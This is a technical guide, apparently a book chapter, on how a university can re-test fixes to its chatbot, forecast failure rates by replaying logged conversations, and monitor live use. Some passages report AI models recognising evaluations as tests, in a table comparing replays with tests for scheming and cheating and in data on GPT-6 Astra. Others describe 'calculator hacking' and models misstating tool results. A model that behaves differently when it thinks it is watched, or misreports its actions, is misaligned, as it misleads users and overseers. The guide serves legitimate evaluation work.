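A re-test puts the same questions to the chatbot with and without a fix, and compares how often each version fails. The university could work in this order:

1. Record every part of the deployed configuration, and change only the fix.
2. Put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day.
3. Ask each question several times.
4. Shuffle the answers, hide which version wrote them, and grade them all by the same rubric, correcting for a model grader's mistakes on each version.
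5. Compare the versions question by question.
6. When the fix is final, repeat the comparison on questions that nobody used to develop it, and run the tests for the other two failures.

### Freezing the configuration

If the vendor updates the model the same week the university rewrites its instructions, either change could explain a fall in wrong answers. Staff therefore need to save the instructions, filters, handbook pages and search index, and note the model version and all its settings.

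A model's name is not enough to identify the version. On 6 August 2026, ChatGPT switched to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). On conversations that users had flagged for errors, OpenAI found that the July version made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. On a similar test, the August version's error rate was roughly 60% lower, but the comparison was with GPT-5.5 Instant. Someone who knew only the name would think these results contradicted each other.

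Settings can matter as much as the model. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. When Kelly and colleagues raised it from low to the maximum for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model's average chance of correctly answering all four questions in a family of similar ones, on four tries each, rose from 35% to 68%. An operator that raised the effort while installing a fix could easily attribute the resulting improvement to the fix.

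Limits on answer length can also determine a test result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a check of 11 current models on one prompt, in which eight failed under a tight limit but gave usable output under a generous one.

The old version may not be available for long. Ten of the 15 models named in the same study had disappeared by 17 August 2026, less than ten weeks after its measurements ended. The university should run the old version on a large set of questions while it still can, and store some of the answers unread for later comparisons.

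### Testing the product that people use

Testers can type questions into the chat window that students use, or send them to the model through the vendor's developer interface. The developer interface is faster, but it may bypass the instructions and filters that protect students.

This difference was central to a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), adds that 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of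 Claude's answers was wrong or outdated.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. The objection is plausible, since Anthropic says its deployed models run with extra monitoring and its own system instructions to reduce election-related abuse. But safeguards against abuse wouldn't necessarily correct a wrong registration deadline.

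A claim that the two interfaces give "comparable" results also needs a margin of error. If testers asked 200 questions through each interface and a third of the answers failed in each, the true failure rates could still differ by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Testers could settle a dispute over this by sending the same few hundred questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing the results for each question.

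The university can use the developer interface for quick checks while it works on a fix. It should run the final comparison through the chat window, using a test account with the same settings as a student's.

### Reported cases, variants and fresh questions

The first questions to re-test are the ones users reported. In its tests on flagged conversations, OpenAI counts answers with any error and, separately, those that repeat the flagged error.

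After a fix, the number of repeated errors and the total number of errors can change by different amounts. Suppose a student reports that the chatbot gave the wrong enrolment deadline. After the fix, it gives the right deadline but the wrong late fee. It no longer repeats the reported error, but the answer still contains an error. OpenAI found a similar pattern with the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

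OpenAI kept the flagged-conversation test for GPT-6 Astra. It also describes using "regression testing" to make sure that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) found in earlier testing. The university can similarly add every confirmed failure to a permanent test set and run the set after each change.

An operator who compares the new answers with the original failures will overestimate the improvement. Suppose students report 100 wrong answers from a university's chatbot, and the chatbot gets each of those questions wrong on 40% of tries. All 100 answers were wrong when reported, but only about 40 would be wrong if staff asked again without changing anything. The university therefore needs to re-run the old version on the same questions and use that result as the baseline.

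Testing close variants of a reported question shows whether a fix works beyond the original wording. Staff can write four variants of each question by rephrasing it, changing the course or date, or adding an irrelevant detail. They need to check the correct answer for each variant, because changing the date may change it.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, failures often depended on which variant of a question was asked. Each of the 12 best models failed only one of the four variants in 61% to 85% of the question families where it failed any. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrong 78 times out of 108, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three combined. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that most models had no problem.

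Testing the chatbot on questions that nobody used while developing the fix shows whether the improvement extends beyond known failures. Staff outside the team can write these questions or take them from recent conversations after removing personal details. If the team reads the failures and adjusts the fix, it can't reuse those questions for this test, so the university needs to keep several batches in reserve.

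The results might look like this:

| Question set | Questions | Old version fails | New version fails | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 100 | 40 | 5 | −88% |
| Close variants | 400 | 120 | 84 | −30% |
| Fresh questions | 2,000 | 160 | 120 | −25% |

The fix nearly eliminates the reported failures but reduces failures on the variants much less, so the team has probably tuned it to particular wordings. The fresh questions give the best estimate of what most students will notice. In this example they are harder than ordinary traffic, which is why 8% fail rather than the 4% the university promised.

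OpenAI's August update also used three sets: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three, so its improvement extended beyond known failures. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

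### Why one try misleads

If a chatbot answers a question wrongly a quarter of the time and the fix does nothing, there is still about a 19% chance (0.25 × 0.75) that the old version fails and the new one passes. The reverse is equally likely. Of 100 such questions, about 19 will look fixed and another 19 will look broken.

Such unstable questions are common. Kelly and colleagues examined why models failed to get whole families right and found that, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Asking a question once cannot show for certain that it is of either kind.

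Repeating questions can also show that versions differ more than a single try suggests. On one try, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. The gap in their chances of getting all four variants right on four tries each was 29.4 points. Some widening was inevitable because small error rates add up over 16 answers. The larger gap matters more to a department that relies on the chatbot for every enrolment than to a student who asks one question.

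Answers can also change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It judged them partly on whether they gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Staff labelled the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and some applied one nation's rules to the whole UK.

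If the university tested the old version of its chatbot on Sunday and the new one on Monday, it could mistake a difference between the two days for the effect of the fix. It should alternate between the versions throughout the test, and repeat the whole test on another day.

More tries don't replace more questions. Four answers to each of 500 questions give 2,000 answers, but answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The approximate number of independent answers is:

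total answers / (1 + (tries per question − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between answers to the same question. With r = 0.5, the 2,000 answers provide about as much information as 800 answers to different questions. To avoid overstating the evidence, staff can calculate the share of failing answers to each question under each version, then compare those shares across questions.

### Blind grading

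The choice of grader matters even when the grader isn't told which version wrote an answer. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study, re-tested 50 published findings about language models on newer models. Only three effects had grown stronger, including the tendency of model graders to prefer their own output. If a fix replaces the chatbot's model with one from the grader's vendor, the new version could gain an unfair advantage, so a model from a company that supplied neither version's model should check the grades.

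Kelly and colleagues ran such a check. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, then Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed those marked wrong and found that about 3% might have been correct or defensible. That review covered only answers marked wrong, so the university's review should also include a random sample of those marked correct.

### Comparing the versions question by question

The totals for the 2,000 fresh questions conceal some useful information. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each version answered every question once:

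| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,790 | 50 | 1,840 |
| Old version fails | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Total | 1,880 | 120 | 2,000 |

The 1,790 questions that both versions pass and the 70 that both fail say nothing about which version is better. The evidence comes from the 140 questions on which they differ. If the fix had no effect, about half of those would fail only on the old version and half only on the new one. McNemar's test measures how far the result departs from an even split:

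chi-square = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 = 11.4

If the fix had no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur about 7 times in 10,000. This probability is called the p-value.

An unpaired test ignores the matching and treats the answers as if they came from two separate sets of 2,000 questions. The overall failure rate is 7%, so it gives:

z = (0.08 − 0.06) / √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 2.5

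Its p-value is about 0.013. The unpaired test is weaker here because the questions differ in difficulty, which adds noise that pairing removes.

Both results pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but with half as many questions only the paired one would. If 45 of 1,000 questions failed only before the fix and 25 only after it, the paired p-value would be 0.017 and the unpaired one 0.08, so an operator that ignored the pairing would miss a real improvement.

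A fix can produce a statistically significant improvement and still miss its target. In the paired data, the failure rate fell by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2. Halving the 8% failure rate would require a drop of 4 points, so the fix works on these questions but falls well short of that.

Some of the 50 questions that fail only on the new version may have been broken by the fix, but others are unstable questions that happened to fail this time. To find out how many such failures to expect by chance, staff can run the old version twice and compare the results. If 45 questions fail only on the first run and 43 only on the second, most of the 50 probably failed by chance too. Staff should ask each of the 50 several more times before trying to repair anything.

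### How many questions a re-test needs

The smaller the change, the more questions a test needs to detect it. For two separate sets of questions, the number needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the fix. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none. The 0.84 sets the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, at 80%.

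| Fall in failure rate | Questions for each version |
|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | 1,100 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

In each row, the fix halves the failure rate, but testing for the rarest failure takes about 40 times as many questions as testing for the most common one. Grading both versions' answers to 47,000 questions would take nearly 1,600 hours at one minute per answer.

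Pairing can reduce the number of questions needed. About 800 paired questions are enough if a fix cuts failures from 2% to 1% without creating any new ones, but the test still needs about 2,300 if the two versions fail independently. The university can estimate the reduction from a pilot of a few hundred questions.

Rare failures are usually better tested with a set of questions that provoke them. The university's privacy promise covers requests for another student's records, and 2% of these succeed before the fix. Sending about 450 such requests to each version would probably be enough to detect a fall to 0.1%. Showing that the fix met its target would take far more, 3,000 requests without a leak.

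### Too many comparisons

An operator that measures enough things will find a change in one of them by chance. Suppose the university compares 20 failure rates that haven't really changed, using a significance threshold of 0.05. If the measures are independent, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.0025. The paired result for the 2,000 questions would meet this threshold, but the unpaired result for the same answers would not.

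The correction also makes real harm easier to miss. A strict threshold is sensible for the failure a fix targets, because the operator wants to claim success. But a lenient threshold is safer for side effects, provided staff repeat the test on new questions before acting on the result.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on replayed conversations, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons. Two categories of disallowed content changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. At that threshold, about one in ten unchanged categories will appear to change, so either result could be due to chance. A second test on an independent set of questions would remove most false alarms, because each has a 5% chance of recurring in the same direction.

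If the team writes ten sets of instructions for the chatbot and keeps the one with the fewest failures, part of that set's lead is probably luck. Stopping a test on the first day the result looks significant also makes the team more likely to mistake luck for an improvement. The university should decide on the main measure and the number of questions in advance, then test the chosen version on new questions.

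### Side effects on other failures

A change meant to improve one kind of answer can worsen another that seems unrelated. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers to hard prompts involving signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 93%. But on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52% and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

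An unpaired test gives z = 2.7 for the rise in hallucination, with a p-value of about 0.007, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the fall in accuracy is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.07.

However, OpenAI rounded the rates to whole percentages, so the true rise in hallucination could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points. At 2 points, its p-value would also be about 0.07. The hallucination rate is one of 25 scores in the addendum, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.002. The published figures therefore suggest a real side effect but don't establish one.

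Results for each question could settle the matter, because both versions answered the same set. Suppose 800 questions changed between hallucination and another outcome, and the net rise was only 2 points, or 80 questions. The paired chi-square would be 80²/800 = 8, with a p-value of about 0.005. But this would show only that the October version hallucinated more than the August one. The versions were seven weeks apart, so attributing the rise to the distress training would require comparing versions that differed only in that training.

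Tests of the August 2026 update gave conflicting evidence about another side effect. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments with the new model, and said it would continue monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

Both results could be correct, since the simulated users pushed the model much harder than most real users do. Failures that are rare in ordinary use are also hard to detect in an online experiment. Finding no increase is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the operator also reports the smallest increase the experiment could have detected.

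The same caution applies to the university's limit of 1 extra percentage point of refusals. Suppose refusals rise from 60 to 68 out of 2,000 questions, with 20 questions refused only before the fix and 28 only after it. The increase of 0.4 points isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.1 points. The true increase could be slightly above the limit, so the university needs to test more questions before it can say it kept its promise.

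After a fix for hallucination, the university should also repeat the paired-name test, the questions in which gender matters and the searches from dummy accounts. After a fix for stereotypes or leaks, it should also repeat the handbook questions. Short versions of these tests are useful after small changes, but they catch only large regressions. To detect a doubling of the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, the university would need about 7,800 questions for each version of the chatbot.

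### Findings that expire

A successful re-test applies to the chatbot as it was when tested, and published findings about models can become outdated quickly. Queen and Zou tried to measure how quickly by repeating 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimated how each effect changed with the models' release dates, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

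| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged, leaking private details from meeting summaries |
| Weakened | 17 | Some social biases, hallucinations in niche subjects, invented names of software packages |
| Persisting | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Graders preferring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choices of "random" numbers |

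In 2023, 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced in one published test were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Stereotypes can last longer. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the study, notes that models kept stereotyping Black women as resilient for more than three years.

An "expired" verdict reflects the overall trend, so some individual models may still show a strong effect. Developers know about widely cited failures and can train against them, so these may also improve faster than obscure ones. The expired finding about meeting summaries doesn't cover leaks through caches or careless file permissions.

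Research on fixes has the same problem, because the models tested are often old by the time the results appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the publication appeared online. Among the 2026 publications, 69% evaluated models at least a year old. An operator that reads about a promising fix should therefore test it on its own model before relying on the published improvement.

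The university should run the full re-test whenever its vendor changes the model, and include a version with each old fix switched off. Suppose the old model invented rules, so the university added an instruction to decline any question unless the chatbot could quote the handbook. If the new model invents rules just as rarely without the instruction, but declines 3% more questions with it, the university can remove the instruction.

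## Replaying real conversations to forecast failure rates

A replay re-tests the chatbot on questions students have already asked, so staff don't have to guess what students will ask. The operator takes real conversations, removes the chatbot's last answer from each, and has the changed chatbot write a new one. The share of new answers that fail is a forecast of the failure rate after release.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this method deployment simulation. Their paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, tests it on four releases of the models behind ChatGPT.

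### How a replay works

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, with instructions and tools as close as possible to those of the released product.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has been tracking, and add any to the list.
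4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of failure, grade the new answers, and record the failure rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to live conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecasts.

The first four steps are a test before release, with unusually realistic questions. The fifth step turns the test into verification because it uses evidence from the chatbot people actually use, which can prove the forecast wrong. Williams and colleagues then check whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the direction forecast, and how close the forecast was.

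### What OpenAI's forecasts got right

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A GPT-5 model graded the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were ways of misleading the user.

None of the 20 covers privacy leaks or gender stereotypes. The closest to hallucination is "fabricated facts", which counts only answers that the model presents as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise. A wrong deadline wouldn't count if nothing in the reasoning contradicted it.

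Williams and colleagues compared how well replay and OpenAI's hard prompts predicted whether live failure rates would rise or fall. The hard prompts come from real conversations that made earlier models fail. They existed for nine kinds of disallowed content, which gave 27 comparisons over three changes of model. Replay was right in 20 of these and the hard prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the live failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay was right in 12 and the hard prompts in 7.

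This is encouraging, but it rests on only 13 cases. In five of them replay was right and the hard prompts weren't, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where the hard prompts had provoked no failures from any model and so couldn't predict a change.

Only four of the 13 cases, all from GPT-5.4, were forecast blind. For the older models, the researchers applied the method in retrospect. Forecasts from replay were right in all four blind cases, and those from the hard prompts were right in two. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

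Forecast and live rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 like a rise from 10 to 100. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some failures are over a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

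### Where the forecasts failed

The researchers had predicted that replay would beat "same as last time" overall, but the results did not support this. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. It came closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

These examples show failures per 100,000 answers:

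| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that the rate in the first row would triple. In the fourth row, however, it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth.

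The forecast for calculator hacking, in the last row, has the largest error, a factor of 21. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed answers would have caught it before that release. Replay can therefore reveal a failure but still give a badly wrong estimate of how often it will happen.

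The comparison with the "same as last time" baseline was also sensitive to a single figure. A copying error put GPT-5.2's registered rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it changed replay's average score from better than the baseline's to worse. An operator should have a second person check the baseline figures before anyone sees the outcome.

### Separating two sources of error

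A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on the older GPT-5.2 conversations:

forecast / live rate = (new model replayed on old conversations / new model replayed on new conversations) × (new model replayed on new conversations / live rate)

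The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the error from the replay environment. The two can partly cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

For GPT-5.4, differences between the replay environment and the product caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since addressed this. The result is encouraging for operators because they can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

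Changes in conversations over time still affect failure rates. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this variation, but the variation suggests that an operator should replay its most recent conversations.

### A forecast that nobody could check

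In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against live rates because it had changed the replay pipeline too much since making them. The forecasts may or may not have been accurate, but without the fifth step OpenAI couldn't use them to verify anything.

An operator can avoid this by keeping the old grader and replay software working until the check is done. If it has to change either, it should run both versions on the same sample of conversations to see how much of any difference comes from the change in measurement.

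As a useful control, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the resulting failure rates with the live ones. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misleading and similar behaviour. OpenAI then forecast changes by comparing the GPT-5.6 Sol replay with the GPT-5.5 replay, so that errors common to both would largely cancel.

According to the card, the grader for fabricated facts also has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the answers it flags are acceptable. Such a grader can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. For example, the university's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. If the university forecasts a true failure rate of 1% and the live rate turns out to be 2%, the grader will flag 3.8% of answers in the replay and 4.5% in live use. The true rate is double the forecast, but the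 share of flagged answers rises by only about a fifth. As in a re-test, people need to label a sample of answers from both the replay and live use.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Williams and colleagues also checked in three ways whether GPT-5.2 identified replays as tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished conversation looked like a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning, both for signs that it suspected an alignment test and for signs that it was considering how someone would grade or monitor it.

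| Source of conversations | Looked like a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Ordinary tests are easy to recognise, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. About 5% of live conversations also looked like tests, and most of these came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. On all three measures, replayed conversations were much closer to live use than the tests for scheming and cheating were.

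The first measure shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked. The other two would miss suspicions that the model didn't write down. Still, replay removes many of the clues that could make a model behave unusually well.

A newer model showed awareness of being tested more often, which is less reassuring. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra had 53% fewer severe misbehaviour flags than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed awareness. Visible awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but the university shouldn't assume that a current model will mistake a replay for real use.

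### What a replay leaves out

A replay stops after one answer, so it can't show how users react. If the new chatbot asks "Which year did you enrol?", nobody replies, and the grader never sees whether the chatbot would have given the right deadline. The earlier answers in the conversation also come from the old chatbot, so the new one may repeat a mistake it wouldn't have made itself. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that may not hold for a chatbot that often asks questions before answering.

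An operator could have another model play the user, but simulated users differ from real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and chatbots with 1,856 in which GPT models played the user. The tasks involved trips, recipes, gifts and learning a new skill. Evaluators flagged significantly more hallucinations in the conversations with people. The researchers attribute this to people's more detailed requests, such as for a specific weather forecast or web address, which called for information the chatbots didn't have.

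The simulated users were also more agreeable. They gave positive feedback in over 99% of conversations, while real people gave none in 72%. A test with such users could easily miss what happens when a student challenges an answer.

The hallucination result is weaker than it looks because the two groups of conversations differed in other ways. People flagged errors in their own conversations, while third parties flagged errors in the simulated ones. People also talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. The chatbots' answers to people were over two and a half times as long as their answers to simulated users, which left more room for mistakes.

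Replays can also leave out important conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If the university also excludes conversations with attachments, its forecast won't cover a student who uploads a transcript full of personal details.

Tools also make replay harder, because an answer may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased chatbot act on live systems could also cause the harm the operator wants to prevent. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When a judge had to pick which of two conversations was real, it initially chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code,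 past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A help desk can usually do something simpler, such as searching a saved copy of the handbook and switching off any function that sends messages or changes records.

Like any random sample of turns, a replay will miss most rare leaks. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of the university's turns mention another student. The university replays 5,000 of those and finds ten leaks, then replays 5,000 other turns and finds none. The estimate is 0.01 × 0.2%, or about 20 leaks per million turns. But finding no leaks in the other 5,000 turns is still compatible with almost 600 more per million, so this method works only if the operator knows where leaks are likely. Tests with dummy accounts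 are a better way to look for leaks.

To check a forecast about stereotypes, the university would have to run its paired-name test on a sample of live requests after release.

### Replaying the university's own logs

Suppose the university writes a new instruction in August to make the chatbot stick to the handbook. Staff draw 3,000 questions about dates, fees and rules from that month's logs, remove personal details, and replay them with the old and new instructions. They grade the answers against the August handbook and correct the rates for the grader's mistakes. After releasing the fix, they do the same with 3,000 questions from September:

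| Chatbot | Questions | Setting | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | August | Live | 4.0% |
| Old | August | Replay | 3.4% |
| New | August | Replay | 1.7% |
| New | September | Live | 2.7% |
| New | September | Replay | 2.4% |
| Old | September | Replay | 5.1% |

The first two rows show that the replay finds too few failures. The fix halves the failure rate in the replay, so a sensible forecast is half the live rate, or 2.0%. This assumes the replay understates both versions' failure rates by the same proportion. Before the release, staff should write down the forecast, the grader's instructions and the dates on which they will measure live traffic. OpenAI, for example, measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after release.

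The live rate in September is 2.7%, plus or minus about 0.6 points. The forecast was too low, and the university has missed its target of 2% or less.

The reason is in the last two rows. September's questions about the new fee waiver were harder, and according to the replay, the old chatbot would have failed on 5.1% of them. The fix still cut failures by about half, as forecast. Without the last row, the university might have abandoned a working fix when it needed to rewrite the fee-waiver pages.

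The university has to save its configuration and handbook, as for any re-test, and record which versions and access rights applied to each conversation. It should also tell students that it replays their conversations for testing, and limit who can open the stored ones.

### Starting from public chats

A university that hasn't launched its chatbot has no logs to replay. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to the release of their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

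The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading and similar behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users, so the forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' models.

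Public chats could give the university realistic requests for career advice to use in its paired-name test, but they won't contain many questions about the university's own fees and deadlines. Old emails to the student office are a better source for those, since they show what students ask in their own words. But emails tend to be longer than chat messages, so the university should replace the emails with real conversations a few weeks after launch and make a new forecast.

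## Monitoring live conversations after release

Only real use can confirm what a replay predicts about a fix. The most convincing check is to give the fix to some randomly chosen students first and compare the answers they get with those other students get over the same days. Even if the fix works in that comparison, the university has to keep sampling conversations, because students' questions, the handbook and the vendor's model will all change.

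### Releasing to a random share of users

Suppose the university has written an instruction that makes the chatbot quote the handbook sentence behind every date and fee. It could release the change like this:

1. Assign students at random, not single turns, so that nobody meets both versions in one conversation. Software can turn each account number into a random-looking number from 0 to 99 and give the new version to accounts below 5.
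2. Stay at 5% for a week and look for obvious trouble, such as error messages, extra refusals and complaints.
3. Widen to 50%. Label random answers from both groups, without telling the labellers which version wrote them.
4. If the new version meets its target and its limits on side effects, give it to everyone, except perhaps a small group that keeps the old version for a few more weeks.
5. Keep labelling a random sample for as long as the chatbot runs.

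The first stage limits the damage from a bad release. If the new version leaked data in one turn out of 1,000, a week of full release would cause about 230 leaks, and a week at 5% would cause about 12. But if it leaked data in only one turn out of 100,000, the week at 5% would probably have no leaks, so a first stage without leaks is little evidence that rare failures are absent.

Common failures are easier to measure. At 5%, the new version answers about 330 handbook questions a day, so collecting the 1,100 answers needed to detect a fall from 4% to 2% takes less than four days. Suppose labellers find 60 faulty answers among 1,500 from the old version and 30 among 1,500 from the new one. The fault rate would have fallen by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2. Both groups asked questions in the same weeks, so a burst of hard questions about a fee waiver can't explain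 the difference.

Comparing two groups of students doesn't suit some fixes. A corrected handbook page reaches every student at once, unless the university runs two search indexes. If a version is known to leak personal data, the university should patch it for everyone immediately rather than leave half the students on it as a comparison group, and verify the patch with dummy accounts.

### Signals and their biases

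Only a random sample of answers gives an overall failure rate without correction. It can also reveal unexpected failures, but it will usually miss rare events such as privacy leaks.

User reports are easy to collect and can come from any conversation, but only from people who noticed a problem and chose to report it. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. A student who believes a chatbot's wrong deadline has no reason to complain until it has passed. Moving the report button can also halve the number of reports.

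Some users reveal a problem without reporting it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsens, and then to judge whether the chatbot caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake, then relied on outdated sources to insist that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area.

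This method is good at finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. It can't measure how common they are, because a student who accepts a wrong fee as correct shows no change of mood. It also covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

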